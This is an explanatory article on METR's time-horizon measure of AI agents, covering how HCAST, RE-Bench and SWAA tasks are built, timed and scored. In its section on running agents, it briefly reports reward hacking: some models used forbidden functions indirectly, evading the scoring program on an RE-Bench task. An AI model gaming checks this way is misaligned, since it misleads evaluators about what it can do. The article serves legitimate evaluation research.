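# Human completion time as a predictor of AI agent success on software and cybersecurity tasks

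## What human completion time measures, and where the idea came from

Human completion time is the time a skilled person with no prior knowledge of the project takes to finish a task. Researchers use it to rate the difficulty of the tasks they set for AI systems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and to predict which ones a system can finish without help. One such task, munge_data, comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A programmer has to work out conversion rules from example files and write a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format, from one layout to another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists its human completion time as 56 minutes.

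Human completion time alone can only rank tasks by how likely an AI system is to complete them. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, success became rarer as human times rose, so a system is usually less likely to complete a 56-minute task than a 9-minute one, but more likely to complete it than an 8-hour one. Estimating the probability of success also requires some knowledge of the system. Kwa and colleagues summarize each system by its 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which they predict it will succeed half the time. They estimate this horizon at about 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and about 110 minutes for its later model o3, so the predicted chance of success on a 56-minute task is somewhat below 50% for o1 and somewhat above 50% for o3.

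Even this is a prediction about tasks of roughly that length, and munge_data could be easier or harder than most of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A forecast based only on human times would give it roughly even odds on each of these tasks. That would be about right for the group as a whole, but far off for the roughly two-thirds of tasks that GPT-5 always completes or always fails.

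### Agents, runs and success rates

The system being tested is an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act on a computer over many steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and manages the loop. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. They gave o1 a different scaffold because it seemed to struggle with tools in the basic one. Each result therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse with another.

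A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat the attempt and report the success rate, the share of runs that succeed. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task; METR now does six runs. A program scores each run. When the score isn't simply pass or fail, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts a run as a success if its score reaches that threshold.

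METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is called a baseliner. A task's human completion time, also called the task length, is an average of the times from its successful baselines.

Baseliners are meant to be new to the project, which greatly affects how long they take. They lack context, meaning the regular staff's knowledge of which faults have come up before, where things are in the code and what the organisation cares about. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a handful of real repairs to METR's own software. One repair took a regular maintainer 5 minutes and a hired programmer 81 minutes. The agents' results on these repairs fitted the hired programmers' times and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. This is a reason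 to rate tasks by the outsider's time, though the sample was very small. METR accordingly compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor.

### Human time, running time and time left alone

The 56 minutes refer to human working time. METR reports that when an agent completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a human would be. The agent produces code faster and takes fewer actions, because it can often write a program in one go and has less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary with the company that serves the model and with the agent's setup.

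An agent's running time can also be far longer than human time. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how a Claude model playing the video game Pokémon spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes. The long run is evidence that the levels were difficult for the agent, but they are still short tasks because task length is measured by human time.

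In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) describes it as an amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace at a given success rate. METR rejects the reading, common among readers, that it measures how long an agent can be left alone. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job*, for example, told subscribers that METR's chart shows how long an AI system will keep working before it gets lost, gets stuck or needs help. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in twenty minutes. It might also work unattended all night through a list of small chores, but that would not show that it can do a task that takes a person eight hours.

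### What counts as one long task

The time has to be serial because many short, independent tasks can add up to a large total of human hours. Suppose an agent works through 1,000 mathematics problems that each take a person an hour. METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could take one problem each and finish within the hour. If the agent solves half of all such problems, it should solve about 500 of these, but the 1,000-hour total can't be used to predict its chance on a problem that takes a person a day. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is similar, because the searchers can divide the text among themselves.

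METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The later hours of work therefore can't be split off at the start and given to someone new.

Plenty of work falls between these cases, and people disagree about where to put it. One such disagreement appears in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023). A commenter argued that AI might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but that a month of original research on a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser) would stay beyond language models without new algorithms. On this view, the difficulty for AI depends on what the person does during the month. Following a long plot is easy for an AI system,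 partly because the work can be divided, but building up a web of new concepts, each dependent on the last, is hard. Ngo replied that summarizing the book was less divisible than it looked. He thought AI would soon write passable summaries but would take much longer to beat an expert who had spent a month exploring how the book's ideas connect.

Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but he predicted that it would become able to do them closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. This weaker claim, if true, is enough to make human completion time a useful predictor, and researchers can test it with a set of timed tasks.

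### Why benchmark percentages are not enough

Researchers usually report what a model can do as a percentage score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems. The score has no meaning outside that benchmark. If a model gets 60% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second may have harder problems, or the model may be weaker at that kind of work, and there is no way to tell which from the two scores alone.

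How the problems are selected also distorts benchmark scores. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert questions. Their developers tested candidate problems on the best language models of the time and favored those the models got wrong. This selection partly explains both the low scores at launch and the gap between models and people. Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that a model solves so many of the problems that the benchmark can no longer measure its ability. This is happening faster and faster, and it leaves no common scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

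Exam designers have long used a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The method can place different tests on one scale. When the candidates are AI models, though, one model's score may depend on which other models took the test, and abilities are in units that mean little to outsiders. Kwa and colleagues use the method's curve but fix each task's difficulty in advance, based on human completion times. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the task ratings, and the model's result is expressed in minutes or hours.

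A rating in human minutes measures how long a task takes people, which may not match how hard it is for a language model. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. A rating based on the models' own failures would be more accurate, but it can only be computed after models have attempted the tasks. Human time is available beforehand, which is worth some loss of accuracy to someone who wants to predict a new model's results.

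### From horizon length to the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues credit two 2020 reports for the funder Open Philanthropy with similar ideas. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He estimated only the computation needed to run such a system and left the computation needed to train one to his colleague Ajeya Cotra. The notion of a horizon seems to have come from her.

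Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be very large. She estimated it as a product:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of horizons' worth of data that training requires. It grows with *P*, the number of adjustable parameters in the model, at a rate set by the constants *K* and α. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process about three or four words, since people read about that many in a second, according to a textbook by the AI safety centre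 CeSIA.

The effective horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra's example is a model that handles customer-service calls. A cautious estimate of its horizon length would be the length of a call, a few minutes. Her best guess was much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is grammatical English, which it can practise a word at a time, and because the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She found anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible for a model with transformative effects. The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty, and it moved her median estimate of the training computation from around 10<sup>31</sup> operations to around 10<sup>38</sup>.

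Cotra's horizon therefore measures how slowly useful feedback arrives during training. It can differ greatly from human completion time. In the customer-service example, a call may take a person five minutes while the horizon is a few words. The AI Futures Project says in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that it knows of no earlier discussion of horizons, but that its own use of the term comes more directly from Ngo.

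Ngo wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a graded scale. He defined a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time *t* for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, a 1-hour AGI at exams and short articles, a 1-day AGI at developing new apps, and a 1-month AGI at founding a company or making scientific discoveries. In 2023 he considered existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to the 1-minute level and a couple of years away from the 1-hour level. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo told the commenter on his essay that the whole point was to compare what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

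He also gave reasons to expect time to matter. Staying coherent over a long period is difficult even for humans. The longer a model works, the further it strays from the situations it met in training. Training on long tasks requires more computation, and each attempt takes longer in the real world, so developers can collect fewer of them. The last two reasons are close to Cotra's and connect her horizon to his. If feedback on long tasks is slow and requires a lot of computation, models will tend to master short tasks first.

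Ngo offered a definition and some rough judgements. In March 2025 METR narrowed the idea so that it could be measured. Kwa and colleagues tested how often an agent met a fixed standard on about 170 specific tasks, most of them from a suite called HCAST, rather than whether it beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. They tested models released from 2019 onwards and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models now finish tasks that take a human about a work week.

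Researchers plot such widely varying times on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as wide as the step from 4 hours to 8. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line on this scale. At 56 minutes, munge_data is about ten doublings above a 3-second task and about three below an 8-hour one.

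## How HCAST and its companion task suites are built

The munge_data task comes from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full suite has 189 tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of time horizons for models that can't write out their reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, with human completion times from 1 minute to 30 hours. They added seven eight-hour research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench suite and wrote 66 questions that take a person seconds, which they named SWAA (Software Atomic Actions).

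Five of their examples show how the work changes with length. The 3-second question comes from SWAA and the others from HCAST.

| Human completion time | Task | What the person or agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | find_shell_script | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | wikipedia_research | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | oxdna_simple | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
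| 56 minutes | munge_data | Work out conversion rules from example files and write a script that applies them |
| 8 hours | cuda_backtesting | Make a tool that tests trades on past data 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

Kwa and colleagues judge that a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. They find that tasks could be valuable as standalone projects only once they take around an hour.

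METR groups similar tasks into families. In one family, the agent makes crossword puzzles, with a 3-by-3 grid as one task and a 5-by-5 grid as another. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest, so each task in a large family gets less weight in the results. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families.

### What METR looks for in a task

Most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic, meaning they require skills people would pay for. Kwa and colleagues expect that someone with a few years' experience in the right field could do most of them. Unlike benchmark developers who kept the questions that models got wrong, METR did not try to make the tasks as hard as possible for people or current models.

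An agent can do every HCAST task by editing text through a command line, and most tasks involve no images. Models are better with text than with pictures, and METR doesn't want an agent to fail a programming task because it can't navigate a graphical interface. The tasks also need little prior context, since the instructions and files supply most of what a newcomer to the project would have to know.

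Outside contributors supplied some of the tasks, and METR wrote a guide for them. *Desiderata*, the part about choosing tasks, favours difficulty that comes from ordinary practical problems, such as a broken Python installation, untidy data or unhelpful search results. It suggests replacing a Mathematical Olympiad paper with a hard bug from someone's own programming project. It also recommends varying the obstacles from task to task. If every task required the agent to log in to a website, a small improvement at logging in could raise scores across the whole suite.

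METR wanted difficulty to be spread fairly evenly because, with many easy tasks, many hard ones and few in between, steady progress would look like a sudden jump followed by a long pause. METR asked contributors mainly for long tasks, ideally at least six hours and sometimes more than 20, because it could make a hard task easier by adding guidance or part of the solution.

Much of the guide is about making scores trustworthy. An agent could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question about digital evidence, so METR prefers that it recover a random ten-character string. An agent asked to train an image classifier and submit its predictions could label the images itself, so in the better version the scoring program runs the classifier on images the agent can't see. METR also prefers tasks that attack an open model running locally to tasks that attack ChatGPT, because OpenAI could change ChatGPT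 at any time, which would change the task.

Some of these substitutions remove part of the job. METR replaces watching a large company's network for an attack with finding the attack in the network's logs, so the agent doesn't have to react while the attack is under way. It also replaces persuading a person to send Bitcoin with setting up a fake cryptocurrency exchange website, which doesn't require persuading anyone. Both replacements are easier to run and score repeatedly, but they are less like what attackers and defenders do.

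### Departures from real work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that all three suites differ from real work in similar ways. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and means the agent has less need to judge what a good result would be. The environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. No task requires the agent to cooperate or compete with anyone else, and few require it to ration a resource.

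A single mistake also rarely makes an agent fail an HCAST task. An agent that breaks its code can usually repair it and carry on, whereas one blunder in chess can lose the game. The main exception is submitting an answer too early. METR made the tasks forgiving partly to save money on baselines, since it would have to pay for more attempts per success if small mistakes could ruin a task.

Most of these departures probably make the tasks easier than real work of the same length. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such features and added the ratings into a messiness score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. These features can also make a task harder to use as a test, because a task with a changing environment and no agreed measure of success is hard to give in the same form to several people and a series of models.

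### Building and checking a task

METR paid contributors $300, and sometimes more, for each hour a professional would need to complete their task. METR had paid out over $100,000 before it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024, according to its *Introduction* to the guide.

Contributors first wrote a plan, for which METR's *Specification* gives an outline. The plan covers what the task should test, which files and outside resources the agent can use, the steps of a solution and where the difficulty lies, how to score the result, and how much time and money a person would need. A task could therefore have a first estimate of human time before anyone had attempted it. METR offered comments on the plan so that contributors could correct a bad design before spending long on the code.

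The finished task consists of instructions, starter files and a scoring function. The instructions usually run from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The starter files for munge_data include its example data. The scoring function is a program that returns a number between 0 and 1. For a conversion script, it could run the script on new data and compare the result with the correct output.

First versions of tasks often have faults, such as a missing file that can make the task impossible or a loophole that can let an agent score well without doing the work. METR therefore generally required a quality-assurance run before it paid for a task. A person skilled in the field, who knew nothing about the task beyond its instructions, tried to complete it with the resources an agent would have. The tester stopped the clock for breaks and while waiting for long programs to run, and wrote down their progress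 every half hour or so. This record helped METR judge the task's difficulty and whether the scoring was sensible.

METR's *Quality Assurance* encourages testers to use AI tools to finish sooner. Their runs mainly check that the task works, and the times aren't equivalent to baseline times. METR still uses these times for some tasks without a successful baseline, because it has nothing better.

Very long tasks could get a shorter check, in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the files, describes how they would approach the problem and estimates how long the whole task would take them. They may get hints or part of the solution. Kwa and colleagues report that people had completed every task in their suite at least once, but many of these attempts came from METR staff or from people working under looser conditions, and those don't count as baselines.

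### Timing people

METR's baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR tries to match each person with tasks in their field.

For the original suite, baseliners and agents both worked in Vivaria, a platform METR developed for testing agents. METR records the baseliner's screen and audio, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating. On HCAST tasks, cheating includes using forbidden AI tools, because the time is meant to measure how long the work takes a person without such help.

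Baseliners earn a bonus for completing a task and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR pays them for up to eight hours on a task. They can also give up and switch to a task where they expect to earn more, which especially affects the times for the hardest tasks.

Kwa and colleagues used 558 baselines from HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 were successful. For HCAST, they averaged the successful times using the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale). For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. A single very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than an ordinary average, and they found that the geometric mean predicted the models' results better.

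One of the paper's authors, commenting on the online essay *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the baselines cost over $150,000, excluding the bounties and the testing system. METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it estimated their times from quality-assurance runs and similar tasks. The essay's author contributed one of these 21 tasks. Its estimate seems to have relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more the more hours the tester reported.

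### From a score to a pass or a fail

Some HCAST tasks give partial scores. For these, METR sets a target score, tells the baseliner to reach it, and uses the same target as the success threshold for agents. The required quality is therefore fixed, while the time humans take to reach it varies.

RE-Bench, by contrast, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering, and a person can nearly always improve the result by working longer. In one, the baseliner has to speed up a language model's training script as much as possible without changing what the script does. In another, they have to repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. In a third, they have to write a program that gets an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve as many competition programming problems as it can.

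None of these tasks has a natural finishing point, so METR gave baseliners eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. Each task therefore has a fixed human completion time of eight hours, and its success threshold is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. If three such people scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, an agent would need 0.6 to pass. Agents that scored 0 and 0.59 would both fail, and so would the person who scored 0.5.

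Unlike HCAST's baseliners, the people who attempted RE-Bench could use AI tools. These tools may have raised their scores, which would make the threshold harder for an agent to meet.

Pass-or-fail scoring also discards how close an agent came. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was nearly two hours, about twice the pass-or-fail estimate. They thought this method made better use of the eight-hour tasks but exaggerated the horizons of recent models, because averaging half the available points on a task is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

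The thresholds can also magnify differences between models. OpenAI's o3 passed 65% of its HCAST runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 58%, but on RE-Bench o3 passed 40% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 4%. The RE-Bench gap could reflect a large difference in research-engineering ability. Because RE-Bench has only seven tasks, the gap could also come from a smaller improvement that put o3 above several thresholds.

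### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set. Keeping the sets apart makes METR less likely to tune the scaffold to the tasks that determine the result. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

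The six attempts at each task add up to about 1,000 runs. METR could in theory finish them in a day, but the evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people must review the results. Reviewers check whether the model's token budget was large enough. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people decide whether to change the scores.

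This review is necessary because automatic scoring can miss rule violations. One RE-Bench task requires building a language model without certain standard functions, including division. Kwa and colleagues found that some AI models used the forbidden functions indirectly, in ways the scoring program couldn't detect, though they say this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

### SWAA and the gap in task lengths

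HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute, which is too long for the earliest language models. GPT-3 completed none of the HCAST or RE-Bench tasks, so its results showed only that its time horizon was short. Without measured time horizons for older models, there was also too little history to establish a trend. In the comments on the contributor's essay, a METR researcher described an early graph that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. When METR extended the trend by a year, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% time horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years.

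Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA to measure older models. Its 66 tasks are single steps that occur in software work and take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Some involve deciding which file is likely to contain a password, which team should investigate an alert, or what to do with a request. Others involve filling in one missing word of code or doing simple arithmetic. They wrote 71 tasks without looking at how models did on them, then dropped the five that more than one baseliner had failed.

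METR employees completed the SWAA baselines in a web application built for more exact timing, because the usual system can add a few seconds to tens of seconds to a measurement, which is too much error for a two-second task. The measured time includes only reading the question and choosing an answer, whereas in an HCAST baseline the person also has to read general instructions and find their way around the environment.

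Most SWAA tasks take people between 2 and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take them more than 4 minutes. Few tasks fall in between, and agents' success rates drop abruptly across this gap. A version of GPT-3.5 succeeded on 95% of SWAA runs but only 1% of HCAST runs. Its 50% time horizon must therefore lie somewhere around the gap, but its exact position depends on the curve that Kwa and colleagues drew between the two groups. The difference in timing methods adds to the uncertainty. Estimates for later models with horizons of an hour or more are better supported, because HCAST has many tasks of about that length.

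### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, by accident or on purpose. A model that has seen a task's solution may succeed just by remembering it. Human time would then predict its success poorly, because recalling the solution to a ten-hour problem may be no harder than recalling the solution to a ten-minute one. METR also tests openly available models through an outside company only if the company agrees not to keep the data.

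The public part of HCAST consists of 11 task families, with times from 1 to 450 minutes. According to *Think Fast*, they include building a basic web server, answering questions about scientific papers, and breaking into a database through a badly protected form. METR has not published the SWAA questions. The RE-Bench tasks are public, but METR stores their solutions in compressed files to make them harder for programs that collect training data to read.

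A task that METR keeps private may still resemble something on the internet. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR labels HCAST tasks as fully private or as having a public problem, a public solution, or a public solution that is easy to memorise. Only 32 of the 170 tasks in the original suite were HCAST tasks with the fully private label. The contributor guide advises against problems from picoCTF, an online security competition, because people have posted many of the answers, but the suite includes a family of picoCTF tasks. METR can't be certain about even the fully private tasks, because it couldn't know whether a contributor had reused an idea elsewhere.

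The contributor tested how much this mattered by repeating the analysis with only SWAA and the fully private HCAST tasks. The forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks moved back by half a year, or by two years when the contributor used only models from GPT-4o onwards. A METR author ran a similar check and found that the time horizon doubled roughly every eight months instead of every seven.

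The agreement suggests that models memorizing published solutions didn't create the trend, but the evidence is weak. METR's author noted that discarding so many tasks makes the uncertainty much larger. Among the fully private tasks shorter than an hour, it was unclear whether longer tasks were harder for models at all. Newer models have also had more chances to train on leaked or similar tasks, and any effect from this would tend to make progress look faster than it was.

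### Time Horizon 1.1 and later changes

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first study and removed 15 tasks, bringing the total from 170 to 228.

| Suite | Original suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
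| Total | 170 | 228 |

METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept. It changed the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. The tasks it removed or rewrote generally had confusing descriptions, errors in their scoring functions, or loopholes that agents could easily exploit. The original checks had missed these faults, which suggests that one successful human attempt isn't enough to prove that a task is sound.

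The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 in the old suite to 31 in the new one, which narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. But METR had human baselines for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite, so most of the new suite's long-task lengths are estimates.

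Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It is therefore safest to compare time horizons from the same version of the suite.

When METR introduced the new tasks, it also moved from Vivaria to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly but measurably worse in Inspect. On the new tasks, each of the three models METR compared performed almost the same in both systems. For example, o3's estimate was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs explained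 most of the changes in its estimates.

The larger suite soon became too easy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already describes it as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Outside researchers continued to use them. In October, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks.

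METR published a broader update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none useful.

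## How accurate the human times are

METR estimates that a skilled outsider typically needs 56 minutes for munge_data, but the true figure could be quite different. Skilled people vary greatly in how fast they finish the same task, and about half of the human baseline attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study failed. For most of the longest tasks, METR has no timed success. Errors in the human times also make predictions of agent success less accurate. If a task rated at one hour really takes three, an agent will probably do worse on it than the rating suggests.

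### Combining several attempts

METR typically has about four people attempt each task, according to Fithian. It combines the times of those who succeed using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the task's human completion time is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, or about 76 minutes. The arithmetic mean would be 110 minutes, because the slowest time has more effect on it.

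Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. For such times, the geometric mean estimates the median, the time within which half of the successful people finish, whereas the arithmetic mean is higher.

Using the arithmetic mean would raise the average human times by about 25%, according to METR's 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon. Tasks would be rated as longer and models would get longer time horizons, even though the models would be unchanged. METR considers the choice of mean one of several judgement calls in which consistency matters most.

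*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on METR's task lengths, explains that one successful attempt is enough for a task to count as baselined, so some ratings are the time from a single attempt rather than an average.

### Failed attempts

Failed attempts also help show how long a task takes. If a skilled person works for three hours without finishing, a statistician using survival analysis would count the attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. METR leaves failed attempts out, and it acknowledges that including them in this way would make the measured task lengths longer.

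Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. They would have needed many more baselines to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise, being interrupted or getting bored.

But the remaining times come disproportionately from fast people, which matters most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. Baselines mostly end at eight hours, so the successful times for both tasks would lie between 1 and 8 hours. The two tasks would get about the same rating, even though 78% of people would finish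 the shorter one within the limit and only 7% would finish the longer one.

If long tasks are rated too short, models that complete them get too little credit. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, as expected if the correction raises older and newer models' horizons by similar factors.

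### Pay and the baseliners' own time horizon

METR's bonuses for success and speed make the problem worse, because someone who is stuck can often earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to another task. When Kwa and colleagues reviewed the attempts, they saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability. If someone who would have needed five hours quits after one, the average doesn't include the five-hour time.

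The baseliners often failed. Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to them as to the models and got a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. That is well below the roughly eight hours one might have expected, given that METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

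Kwa and colleagues think the figure is too low because the pay scheme caused many of the failures. A person who gives up after 40 minutes to try an easier task might have finished the harder one if they had kept going. METR designed the scheme to collect successful times cheaply, so it is a poor test of how often people succeed when they keep trying.

The online essay *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for using the human success rates anyway. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so it makes little sense to require a "human-level" AI to succeed half the time at every length. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners puts their success rate at about 22% on the longest tasks in the suite. The essay proposes defining a model's horizon instead as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the baseliners. By that definition, GPT-5's horizon was about 4.5 hours,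 roughly twice its 50% time horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because its fitted curve stayed above the human curve up to that task length. The essay warns against taking this number seriously. If well-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes. The estimate is too sensitive to human motivation to settle whether models have caught up with people, but this sensitivity shows how much METR would gain from baselines in which people had good reason to keep trying.

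### Time spent on instructions

People spend some of the recorded time on things other than solving the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes could therefore involve anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work.

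This overhead matters less as tasks get longer. Five minutes of reading is half of a ten-minute task but only about 4% of a two-hour one. So the shortest HCAST tasks are probably easier, relative to longer ones, than their ratings suggest.

Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic. This is a normal part of a professional's work, unlike reading the instructions. But a language model may be able to produce the commands without looking them up, so this time can add to a task's rating without making the task harder for an agent.

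### How much individual times vary

In March 2026 METR estimated how far a task's rating is likely to be from its true length, meaning roughly the average time METR would get from a very large number of successful baselines. That average would still leave out people who failed and include time spent on instructions, so it has the same biases as the ratings.

METR compared how long different people took to complete the same task. It modelled each time as the true length multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for every task. It found that about 80% of single attempts take between roughly a third of the true length and three times it. If munge_data's rating was based on a single attempt, its true length could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 minutes to two and a half hours.

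When no one has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR checked these estimates on tasks that later had successful baselines, and about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for tasks that no baseliner has completed may well be worse, since the check couldn't include them.

Averaging several attempts reduces the random error. In METR's model, the logarithm of a single time has a standard deviation of 0.78, and the average of *n* successful attempts has a standard deviation of 0.78/√*n*. Since 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, 80% of ratings should fall within this factor of the true length:

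exp(1.28 × 0.78/√*n*)

The factor is 2.7 for one attempt, which METR rounds to three, and about 1.6 for four attempts. For a task with a true length of 60 minutes, these factors give the following ranges.

| Basis of the rating | Range containing 80% of ratings |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 22 to 163 minutes |
| Two successful attempts | 30 to 122 minutes |
| Four successful attempts | 36 to 99 minutes |
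| Researcher's estimate | 16 to 230 minutes |

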